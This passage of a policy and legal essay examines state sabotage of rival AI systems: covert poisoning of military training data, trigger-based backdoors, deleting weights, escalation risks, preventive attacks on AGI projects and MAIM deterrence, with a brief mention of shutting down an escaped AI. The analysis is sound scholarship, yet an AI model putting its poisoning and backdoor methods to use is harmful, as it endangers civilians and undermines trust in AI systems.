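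White is therefore too pessimistic if the claim is that the law treats early tampering as neutral. But the prohibition on force does not fill the whole gap, because it imposes no duty to choose the least harmful method or to keep monitoring the effects on civilians. B may also be unable to show that A used force until the drones have killed people.

White looks for an additional limit in the Martens Clause, which states first adopted in a Hague convention of 1899. The modern version, in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I, provides that in cases not covered by treaties, people remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". White would apply the clause before a war begins, requiring the saboteur to consider how foreseeable the harm is, whether civilians depend on the systems that might fail, and whether anyone could control or reverse the damage.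 A planted image set that might corrupt hospital software would be harder to defend on all three counts than a fault confined to one military sensor.

White concedes much of the case against this proposal. Most lawyers treat the clause as part of the law of armed conflict, so on their view it does not apply in peacetime, just as the rules on attacks do not. Its content is also unclear, since some see it as a source of law and others as little more than a tautology. Even if it did apply in peacetime, White accepts that it would not supply precise rules, identify the saboteur or provide a means of enforcement.

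The clause's wording is another problem, because it protects "civilians and combatants" and there are no combatants without an armed conflict. White cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 use of the clause as a sign that it can help the law respond to new technology. The Court did praise it for that, but relied on it to confirm that humanitarian law governs nuclear weapons in war. Applying it to peacetime conduct would go well beyond that.

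The clause may still help governments explain why it is wrong to secretly endanger civilians in a future war. If they want a rule that a court could apply to A, they would do better to say in their national positions that foreseeable deaths from poisoned data count towards a use of force, however long after the poisoning they occur.

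## What state cyber doctrine says

The United States, Britain, France, Israel, China and Russia all prepare for cyber operations in war, but none appears to have publicly named enemy AI systems as a category of target. Their doctrine refers to data, information systems and military capabilities, terms broad enough to include a model that recognises tanks.

### American strategy and doctrine

The United States has published much more than the others. Its current national policy is *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America*, which the White House released on 6 March 2026. The think tank CSIS describes the four-page text as more a statement of goals than a strategy in *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* The administration promises to use the "full suite" of defensive and offensive cyber operations to influence adversaries' behaviour, according to Axios' *Trump administration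 drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026).

The strategy's AI provisions are mostly defensive. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarises a commitment to secure American AI, from data centres to models. The administration also wants to counter the spread of foreign AI platforms that "censor, surveil, and mislead their users". This is the closest the strategy comes to treating foreign AI as an adversary, but the concern is with products gaining users abroad, which a government can oppose through diplomacy or trade rules without cyber operations.

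The Pentagon's plans are less clear. On 2 September, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) described a forthcoming strategy, the department's first since 2023, under which staff would plan cyber operations alongside air strikes. There is no public sign that it has appeared. Later that month Katie Sutton, the assistant defense secretary for cyber policy, spoke of using cyber tools to deny data to adversaries "as we go into a kinetic fight". Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*, reports that she mentioned data poisoning only as a risk to American systems. Sutton also said that commanders ask for far more cyber operations than her forces can carry out. A plan to corrupt a model that an enemy might field in two years would therefore compete with more urgent requests.

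President Trump's main order on military AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is also largely defensive. It requires agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. It also makes foreign AI technology, which it defines to include chips, data pipelines and labelling systems, a priority for intelligence collection. A saboteur would need this intelligence, but the public text does not order sabotage.

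The memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, and that annex may cover what the public text omits. The Biden administration memorandum it replaced had a classified annex that covered "countering adversary use of AI", according to the White House text.

The United States also has not clearly explained how it would respond if another state sabotaged American AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. The group's top priority was a clear government policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets.

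Military doctrine is broader than these policy statements. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series*, Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers of the Netherlands Defence Academy quote an American definition of offensive cyber operations. It covers gaining access to an adversary's information or information systems, as well as manipulating, disrupting or destroying them. Copying B's weights, deleting them and spoiling a training run would all meet this definition. The label "offensive" has no legal effect, so an offensive operation may or may not be an attack under the law of armed conflict.

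American doctrine groups cyber operations with other "non-kinetic fires". Bobenrieth and Watts expect local commanders to order these fires more often as headquarters disperse to survive. They describe a 2017 exercise in which a military lawyer less than a year out of law school was the only lawyer advising a corps operations centre for three weeks. Such a lawyer might have to decide quickly whether deleting an enemy AI model is an attack, and would find no clear answer in the American manual.

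### Military operations and covert action

Who may order the sabotage of a foreign AI system depends on which part of American law applies. The armed forces act under Title 10 of the US Code, and their orders pass from the president through the defense secretary to Cyber Command. Title 50 governs covert action, which means activities meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government acknowledging its role. The president must approve covert action in a formal finding, and the government must notify Congress.

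Title 50 excludes "traditional military activities" from covert action, so a military operation can be secret without being covert action. Lawyers disagreed about whether secret military hacking fell within that exclusion until 2018, when Congress largely settled the matter by treating clandestine military cyber operations as a traditional military activity. The same year, Trump issued a classified order, NSPM-13. According to the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), the order focused on delegating the defense secretary's powers so that Cyber Command could act more quickly. Before the March strategy came out, DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reported that officials planned to re-examine the order.

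If State A were governed by US law, Cyber Command could delete B's weights during the war under Title 10. In peacetime, Cyber Command could poison B's training data as a clandestine military activity, or an intelligence agency could do it under a presidential finding. The choice affects who approves the operation and which members of Congress hear about it. It does not affect B's rights under international law, because a presidential finding cannot make coercive intervention lawful.

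A presidential memorandum of August 2026 lets vetted American firms disrupt foreign criminal groups if the government approves each operation. It excludes state-directed hackers (Stanciuc, 2026, *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*), so it would not let a contractor corrupt a foreign army's model.

### Conti's case for covert data poisoning

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI before any war begins. The official documents make no such recommendation. Conti wrote the article as a graduate student at the army's law school and gives only personal views, so it is not evidence of American policy.

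The military argument for poisoning is that it takes few resources to do and a great many to find and repair. It might make an enemy drone mistake American vehicles for something else, or make enemy commanders lose faith in their models and return to slower human analysis. Conti proposes that an intelligence agency lead the operation under Title 50, with technical support from the military, and compares this arrangement to the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound.

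A presidential finding could authorise such an operation under American law. Conti also relies, less convincingly, on a Defense Department intelligence manual. The manual permits exploiting foreign military technology for intelligence, but that permission does not clearly extend to breaking it. The article omits sovereignty and intervention, the peacetime rules B would most likely invoke.

Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict does not bind the United States in peacetime but would use its principles as guidance. Under distinction, planners would target a model that identifies military vehicles and avoid systems that support civilian infrastructure. Under proportionality, they would design any trigger to work only in clearly defined military situations, because a misidentification could later cause physical destruction. Necessity would require a concrete military advantage, and Conti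 cautions planners not to claim that poisoning will "ensure misidentification" when it can only make misidentification more likely.

This guidance would rule out some reckless operations, such as corrupting a public dataset that hospitals also use. But it would be voluntary, and it conflicts with part of the military argument, because Conti counts as a benefit of poisoning the enemy "misfires" that the proportionality guidance is meant to prevent. A backdoor that responds only to a marking on American tanks would come closer to meeting Conti's standard than ordinary poisoning.

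Conti concedes several risks. China and Russia are improving their defences and could poison American models in return, and the United States is especially exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. An enemy might also keep using a corrupted system because it is still destructive enough. If that system then killed civilians, the enemy could blame the United States, particularly if it had found evidence of tampering. Conti also admits that poisoning could reduce trust in AI around the world, but considers this acceptable for the sake of protecting American troops.

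The first civilians harmed by a faulty targeting model would probably be those near the enemy's own operations. Conti discusses their deaths mainly as a threat to American credibility. A fuller proportionality assessment would count the deaths themselves, regardless of who was blamed.

### Britain, France and Israel

The National Cyber Force, a partnership between the defence ministry and the intelligence agencies, carries out most of Britain's offensive cyber operations. In a 2023 public account of its methods, the force said it seeks a "cognitive effect", which can mean making adversaries distrust their information or equipment, sometimes without realising that a cyber operation is responsible. Ministers oversee the force, which undertakes to keep its operations accountable, precise and calibrated. The account does not name AI models as targets. Secretly corrupting a model would fit the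 force's approach, because B's officers might stop trusting the model without knowing why, but poisoning a public dataset would be hard to call precise.

France comes closer to describing data poisoning. The public version of its offensive cyber doctrine, released by the armed forces ministry in 2019, lists discreetly altering an adversary's data or systems as a way to affect the adversary's perceptions and ability to analyse. The ministry did not mention AI models there, but corrupting a model's training images would fit the description well. Offensive cyber operations take place under the president's authority and on the orders of the chief of the defence staff.

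Israel has published a detailed legal position but no comparable operational doctrine. The Israeli army's 2015 strategy document treats cyberspace as an area of combat, for attack, defence and intelligence. The document does not name enemy AI systems as targets, and Israel does not publicly explain who must approve an offensive cyber operation.

### China, Russia and the United Nations

China created a separate Cyberspace Force under the Central Military Commission in 2024 and presents it as defensive. Chinese military scholars write about interfering with an enemy's algorithms, but their articles are not official doctrine.

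In a 2021 position paper, China urged prudence in applying the law of armed conflict to cyberspace and argued that states should not recognise cyber war as lawful. The concern is that rules for fighting a cyber war would make it seem acceptable. The preamble to Additional Protocol I addresses the same concern by declaring that nothing in the Protocol legitimises aggression. Leaving the rules vague also does not prevent cyber operations.

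Russia's defence ministry was more specific in its 2011 paper on military activity in the "information space". The paper endorsed limits on indiscriminate information weapons, special protection for systems whose failure could cause industrial disasters, and a ban on perfidious methods, but it did not address AI. Russia has offered little comparable detail in later diplomacy. Biller, writing for the Lieber Institute, treats the silence of both countries on wartime cyber operations as a sign that states have not reached a consensus.

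States discussed these questions in a UN working group until July 2025. In its final report, the group reaffirmed that the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations only during an armed conflict, and warned against invoking the law in ways that might legitimise conflict. The group made more progress on voluntary norms, such as restraint towards critical infrastructure, and produced checklists for them. Biller explains that some states prefer norms because norms are flexible, whereas legal rules would constrain those states.

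A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, replaces the working group, so governments will no longer have to negotiate a new mandate every few years to keep talking. The 2025 report provided for regular plenary meetings and specialised groups, with decisions by consensus. Because any government can block an agreed definition of "attack", the forum is more likely to produce further norms and national statements. For example, if B designated its shared data centre as critical infrastructure, it could invoke the voluntary norm against A without waiting for states to agree on the status of data.

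### Legal review of sabotage tools

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy. Its law of war manual says that not every cyber capability is a weapon and leaves it to the military departments to specify which ones need review.

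The Tallinn Manual defines cyber weapons by their capacity to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. Malware that makes servers burn clearly qualifies. A program that deletes model weights may also qualify, depending on the disputed question of whether loss of functionality or data counts as damage. A state could avoid many legal reviews by defining damage narrowly, but Article 36 also covers "methods" of warfare, meaning the ways a state conducts hostilities. If A's army adopts data poisoning as a regular technique, it should review that technique even if no single poisoned image is a weapon.

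An intelligence agency that covertly plants bad data in peacetime may not think of itself as waging war, and may never show its plan to the military's weapons lawyers. But Conti's operation would be meant to weaken an enemy in a later war, which is a good reason to review the technique beforehand, whichever agency carries it out.

A review of a sabotage tool would mainly assess whether A can direct the tool at a military objective and limit its effects. It would not decide whether a particular attack is proportionate. To test a backdoor, A could train several models on the altered images, including a military model and a civilian driving model, and measure how each performs with and without the trigger. If the military model overlooks only A's marked tanks and the civilian model works normally, A has evidence that it can limit the effects. If both models start to miss ambulances, A should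 redesign the images or abandon them.

These tests are limited because A may not know what other data B will use or how often B will retrain its model. The same difficulty affects a tool that itself contains AI. Pouw and Pijpers question whether Article 36 reviews can adequately assess systems that adapt and may act differently after the review. A could partly address this by fixing the tool's behaviour before use or by repeating the review after significant changes.

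Biller expects AI-driven cyber operations to become too fast for lawyers to approve each target, so lawyers would instead approve broad categories of capability after testing. Responsibility would shift from individual operators towards commanders and system designers. This might work for malware that recognises one type of military radar. It is less suitable for a shared data centre, where the lawfulness of a shutdown depends on which hospitals are using the servers that day. Biller notes that this may also force governments to settle, at least internally, what the law requires, since they cannot program malware to spare protected data until they have decided whether civilian data is protected.

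## How sabotage of AI could escalate a conflict

A government that discovers sabotage responds to what it thinks the other side did and plans to do next, and it may be wrong about both. An operation could therefore lead to a wider war even if the attacking state's lawyers have approved it.

### How the fighting could spread

Suppose states A and B are in a tense standoff but not yet at war, and A breaks into B's training servers to find out how capable B's new model is. A has a strong reason to spy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. But an intruder who can copy the weights can often delete them too. If B finds the intruder, it may assume that A plans to delete the weights, and may strike A's servers or the unit that runs A's hackers to prevent it. *Preparing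 the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes this danger and notes that such a suspicion could be correct, since states do enter networks in advance to prepare for later attacks. The legal difference between copying and deleting does not help B much, because B has to decide how to respond before it knows which one A intends.

B could also blame A for something A didn't do. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, such as faulty chips or software errors. If B's run collapses in the same week as a border clash, B's leaders may suspect A, and their engineers may be unable to rule out poisoned data. If B then wipes A's model in retaliation, A sees an unprovoked attack. Stuxnet was designed to make sabotage look accidental, and it showed the operators at Natanz normal readings while their centrifuges broke. Now that governments know such sabotage is possible, they may be more likely to mistake a real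 accident for an attack.

Sabotage is more dangerous if it reaches systems connected to nuclear weapons. State A might shut down a data centre to stop State B's target-recognition model without knowing that the same centre processes data from B's missile-warning radars. B's commanders would be less able to detect incoming missiles and might conclude that A was disabling their warning system before a nuclear strike. They could put their nuclear forces on alert or give junior commanders the authority to launch, and either step would alarm A.

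Tampering with a weapon could bring a third country into the conflict. If State A deceives State B's drone and the drone fires on a ship from State C, C will probably blame B. B can accuse A, but may be unwilling to share the evidence. C might then retaliate against B or, if it believes B, against A. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in a Polish village near Ukraine, and early reports blamed Russia. Poland and NATO soon concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile, and nobody retaliated. Investigators could examine that missile's wreckage, but a drone's wreckage might reveal little about why its AI model selected the wrong target.

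A conflict can escalate even when neither side misunderstands the other. If A believes that B's next model will leave it permanently behind, A may prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance of winning. A might begin by corrupting the training run and, if B recovers, then bomb the data centre.

### Survey experiments

Researchers have tested whether cyber operations make people want to use military force, though not with AI systems as the target. The largest such survey, reported in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), asked 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel to propose a strategy for a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers with a territorial dispute. The researchers varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could choose to respond with cyber operations. They concluded that cyber operations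 offer a way out of a crisis, because even people inclined to escalate tended not to choose military force when they could use cyber operations against the other side.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, objects that this conclusion goes beyond the findings, because the studies were not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a crisis. The objection is sound, because a respondent who chooses hacking over an air strike shows a preference, but the outcome also depends on how the hacked country reacts. *Wargames as Data* (2023) identifies the same weakness in survey experiments generally, which are short and cannot easily include interaction between opponents.

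A smaller online experiment had a less clear result. Its 800 respondents chose to limit escalation about 43% of the time, and their choices seemed to depend on the type of government involved, according to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018).

Surveys like these are most useful for showing how much retaliation the public might support. To learn whether sabotage of AI would change that support, researchers could tell half the respondents that the sabotaged system was an ordinary military computer and the other half that it was an AI system that would have decided the balance of power. The Atlantic Council's experiment did not make that comparison.

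### Wargames

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a longer and more demanding test with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers told some teams that they had a cyber weapon likely to cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and some that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. Teams planned a response to a limited crisis and then to a severe one, in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

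| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert in the limited crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Only we have the cyber weapon | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides have it | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour has it | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side has it | 28% | 0% |

Many vulnerable players said the weakness had made them more cautious, although many scholars had expected the vulnerable teams to be the most dangerous because they might launch their weapons before losing control of them. The teams with the cyber weapon took more risks. In the severe crisis, 43 teams wrote plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these plans, 39 used the cyber weapon, including 19 that combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Just over 30% of the teams that had not been given the weapon wrote it into their plans anyway.

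Vulnerability created a different danger, because some teams responded to it by automating nuclear launch or delegating it to lower-level commanders. One team ordered those commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any successful attack on the command system, even a non-nuclear one. A similar risk arises if A disables a data centre without knowing what else depends on it.

At most about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the gap between 21% and 11% may be due to chance. The teams also had no live opponent, and Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon more effective than a real one would probably be. Their finding about overconfidence still seems relevant to AI. If A has secret access to B's targeting model, A may send in aircraft it would otherwise have held back, and discover too late that B had a spare copy.

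Another wargame, Tantalus, had 1,090 players across 394 games. Players chose an action, saw any threats from other players, and could then change their choice before acting. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, report that threats were as likely to stop a planned cyber operation as a planned conventional attack. They add that cyber operations may be less escalatory than people first feared. However, players rarely tried to deter cyber operations and seemed to accept them as inevitable. They might be less willing to accept an operation that threatened an AI model they considered vital to their country.

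None of these games tested whether a government would blame an enemy for an accident. The nearest evidence comes from tabletop games in a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). In one game, a private security firm was highly confident that Russia was behind a cyberattack, another firm blamed activist hackers, and the US National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. The more players doubted that a government was responsible, the more slowly and tentatively they responded. Some were still willing to begin retaliating against Russia without being certain, because the attack was so severe. These players knew that an attack had taken place, whereas B's leaders would not know whether a failed training run was caused by one. That should make them more hesitant, unless they were already expecting sabotage.

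### What states have done

Governments have mostly avoided answering cyber sabotage with military force. Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with air strikes or missiles. In 2012 malware wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and between 2011 and 2013 hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. US officials blamed Iran for both attacks, which may have been a response to economic sanctions as much as to Stuxnet.

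The Atlantic Council gives two examples of states choosing cyber operations over force. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in 2015, Russia used economic threats and flooded Turkish networks with traffic. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, the United States responded with a limited cyber operation instead of air strikes. These cases are evidence that hacking can replace a military response to a physical attack, but much weaker evidence of how a government would respond if someone hacked something it valued highly.

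According to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, academic studies using historical data, surveys or simulations have found little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation. The historical record may make cyber operations look safer than they are, because governments tend to choose operations they don't expect to start a war. It also leaves out sabotage that nobody has discovered.

The larger problem in applying this record to AI is that the target may be worth more to the state that loses it. Iran could replace its centrifuges and continue enriching uranium. If B loses a training run but has backups, it may also prefer to repair the damage quietly. But if B believes the first country to build a certain model will stay ahead permanently, it may regard a six-month delay as a strategic defeat. No state is known to have sabotaged another's AI project on that scale. Iran's strikes on Amazon's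 data centres in the Gulf came after the war had started, so they do not show whether such sabotage could start one.

### Attacking early to stop a rival's AI

The best-known study of the fear of falling permanently behind is Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper from RAND, an American research organisation. It examines when a state might use force to stop a rival from obtaining artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can at least match human abilities across a wide range of tasks. A preventive attack responds to an expected change in the balance of power, not to an imminent attack.

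RAND's analysis has four main variables: the kind of power shift a government expects, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway (quoted from a later version of the paper in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*). The risk of attack is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect this to happen quickly and the first country to develop AGI to keep its lead. If armies and companies adopt AI slowly, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

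The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also concludes that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A country that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may have better weapons because of it. A country that is behind has more to fear, but it would have to risk war based on a forecast.

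Rendall and colleagues also see reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take the same risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

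Much therefore depends on what leaders believe. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. It also predicts that China will follow American progress closely, so this scepticism might not last. Clark points out that advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI could become may help them prepare, but may also give them a reason to attack.

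RAND suggests making an attack less useful by spreading AI development across protected data centres with spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry. B's backup of its weights provides such resilience on a small scale. However, dispersed and hidden facilities are harder for A to monitor, which could increase its fear of what B is building.

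### How a leading state could calm its rivals

A leading state could also try to convince its rivals that they have less to fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might do this if other countries thought it was close to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way against everyone else indefinitely. They define restraint as deciding not to threaten another country's survival even when it would be easy. They are not sure that AI could provide a decisive strategic advantage, but a rival might attack because it feared one.

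Such a promise is hard to believe because a penalty that deters the United States today might seem trivial once it was far more powerful. Its leaders could also change, or become more aggressive as domination came within reach. Patell and Guest use a simple model to show how much this second problem matters. Let *c* be the cost to the rival of fighting now, *V* its loss if the leading state later dominates it, and *p* the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive. The rival holds back only if

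*p* ≤ *c* / *V*

If domination would be ten times as bad for the rival as war, the rival attacks once it puts the probability of being dominated above 10%. The calculation assumes that no penalty is large enough to stop an aggressive government. If a penalty were large enough, a change of leaders would not matter.

A state cannot reassure its rivals by spending money to show good intentions, because a state that secretly plans to dominate them has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack and would spend just as much. A penalty that applies only if the state breaks its promise is more convincing, but in the model it must be at least as large as the gains from domination.

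The United States could take modest steps now, such as keeping up regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave. Congress could demand a larger role in decisions to strike first and tighten the rules on covert action, which sometimes let a president inform only a few senior members. Patell and Guest think each measure would probably be inadequate alone, but several together might reassure a rival.

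Their more speculative ideas would impose penalties or physical limits. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This conflicts with RAND's advice to protect AI infrastructure, because it works only if the chips remain vulnerable. The United States could also build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would have to verify that it had no other weapons or secret data centres, and either side might try to fool the system that determines whether an attack has occurred.

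Patell and Guest accept that these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure. In the example with a 10% threshold, lowering the rival's estimate from 12% to 8% would be enough to prevent an attack. But some measures could have the opposite effect. If the Pentagon announced special rules for weapons invented by AI, for example, a rival might conclude that such weapons were on the way.

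## Proposals to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Governments can prevent attacks on AI projects by reassuring their rivals, or by threatening such attacks in advance so that no government dares to start a project its rivals would find intolerable. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes the second approach and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data.

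### What MAIM involves

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that something like MAIM already exists, and that states should preserve it and make it safer. They argue that the most advanced AI projects need huge, exposed data centres that a capable state could disable, so a government that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to interfere. In a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Oscar Delaney calls the two claims "descriptive" and "normative" MAIM. Evidence for the first does not establish the second, because sabotage could be likely without being desirable.

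The threatened measures escalate in stages. A state that suspects a dangerous project begins with espionage. It can move on to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that the failure looks like an accident, and then to open cyberattacks. After that, it can physically attack data centres and their power supply, and then widen hostilities to targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the target chances to back down. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, adds that the saboteur may need to try the milder methods to find out whether they work.

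To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to tell each other what would lead to each step of escalation. They also want data centres to be built far from cities and to be open enough about their work that rivals can tell whether they are pursuing superintelligence or running a consumer chatbot. Hendrycks and Khoja later added that states should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

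To meet this last condition, a country would have to leave some of its most valuable research open to attack. Barnett and Scher (2025) explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the acceptable range of security is narrow, because it has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and sabotage it.

### Preventing a project and punishing an attack

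Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment. A country that launches a nuclear strike may destroy its target, but it expects to be destroyed in return. MAIM relies mainly on what strategists call denial, since the saboteur threatens to make the project itself fail. Only the wider hostilities at the top of MAIM's escalation ladder are clearly punishment.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists seven features that make MAD work. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger, and the victim can see it coming and knows who is responsible. The victim's own weapons will probably survive to strike back, and they will almost certainly do terrible damage. Nuclear weapons also don't launch themselves, and both sides understand the arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney find each of these features missing or doubtful in MAIM.

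Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because a state that sabotages a project in advance does not need to survive an attack and retaliate. They are right about retaliation, but a state that threatens preventive sabotage needs good visibility into its rival's activities even more than a nuclear power does, because it has to act on a forecast, while a nuclear power can wait until its enemy launches something.

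The argument for MAIM can be set out as five premises:

1. States will fear a rival's superintelligence enough to act.
2. They can see it coming.
3. They can sabotage it well enough to matter.
4. Their threat to do so is credible.
5. The target will back down and not retaliate.

### Fear of a rival's superintelligence

Hendrycks and Khoja think sole control of superintelligence would differ in kind from the advantages in aircraft or ships that states already tolerate in their rivals, because its owner could keep inventing new weapons faster than anyone could respond. Even the developer's allies would worry that the developer might lose control of it. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects because Russia has little chance of competing with them.

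The fear depends on one country getting far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney doubted in 2025 that this would happen, because China was only about six months behind and could probably steal American model weights. Nuclear weapons might also keep their value. Delaney notes that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even a swarm of tiny drones sent to jam missile launchers would probably miss some launchers, which could leave dozens of warheads.

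Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could grow very quickly once AI systems do AI research by themselves, a process they call an "intelligence recursion". A commenter defending MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. If so, stealing weights, one of the mildest steps on the escalation ladder, might remove the reason for taking the others. It is also the step that the law of armed conflict restricts least.

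This premise requires only that leaders believe they are in danger. Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.

### Seeing it coming

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that foreign intelligence services can count chips and data centres fairly easily, but that a better algorithm may matter just as much and leaves little visible evidence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed far less infrastructure than leading American ones, and senior US officials said it surprised them.

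Misjudging a rival's AI project is dangerous whether a government overestimates or underestimates the threat. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. It might also overlook a new kind of model and fail to act until it is too late. Each government also knows that the other might attack by mistake, which gives it a reason to strike first. More spying would reduce these mistakes only up to a point, because a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up, and the rival may treat the spying as theft.

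Hendrycks and Khoja propose that an intelligence recursion, in which humans no longer direct AI research, should be a red line that triggers sabotage. MIRI considers this very late, since the project might by then be close to a decisive advantage. The red line is also hard to identify. AI does a gradually increasing share of AI research, so there may be no particular day on which a foreign government can say that humans have stopped directing it. Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a finished model more capable by giving it new tools.

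According to Hendrycks and Khoja, deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system that starts designing its successor inside a company's servers is harder to notice than a national blackout.

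Hendrycks and Khoja also want inspections, which states could demand under threat of sabotage. MIRI calls this reasoning circular, because a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The government could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival admitted inspectors, but the rival would have good reason to resist what amounts to blackmail.

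MIRI would prefer an earlier red line, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can see both much more easily, so this seems the best answer to the problem of visibility. But such a red line would also stop a lot of ordinary AI development, and enforcing it would mean threatening factories and data centres that may have no connection to any army.

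### What sabotage can achieve

Frontier AI projects look vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that training requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

Stopping a project is harder than damaging it. MIRI explains that developers track a model's performance throughout training and can return to a copy saved before any tampering. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is often spread across several sites and operators, so staff who noticed malware destroying some machines could switch off the rest. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects without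 halting them.

Cutting off the electricity may not work either. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, studied how American authorities might shut down an AI system that had escaped control. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A foreign saboteur who cut the power lines would have the same problem.

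A 2026 simulation of physical strikes on American and Chinese AI infrastructure estimated how long the destruction would delay superintelligence if the target kept racing to build it. The estimates depended heavily on whether the attacker could stop the target from replacing its chips.

| What the attacker destroys | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 50–90% of existing computing power | Little delay, because new chips soon replace the old ones |
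| The main chip factories | Nearly ten times the delay if done early, but little if most of the chips needed are already installed |
| Both | A similar maximum delay, but the strikes remain useful for longer |
| Both, followed by 90% of new computing power every month | A much longer delay |

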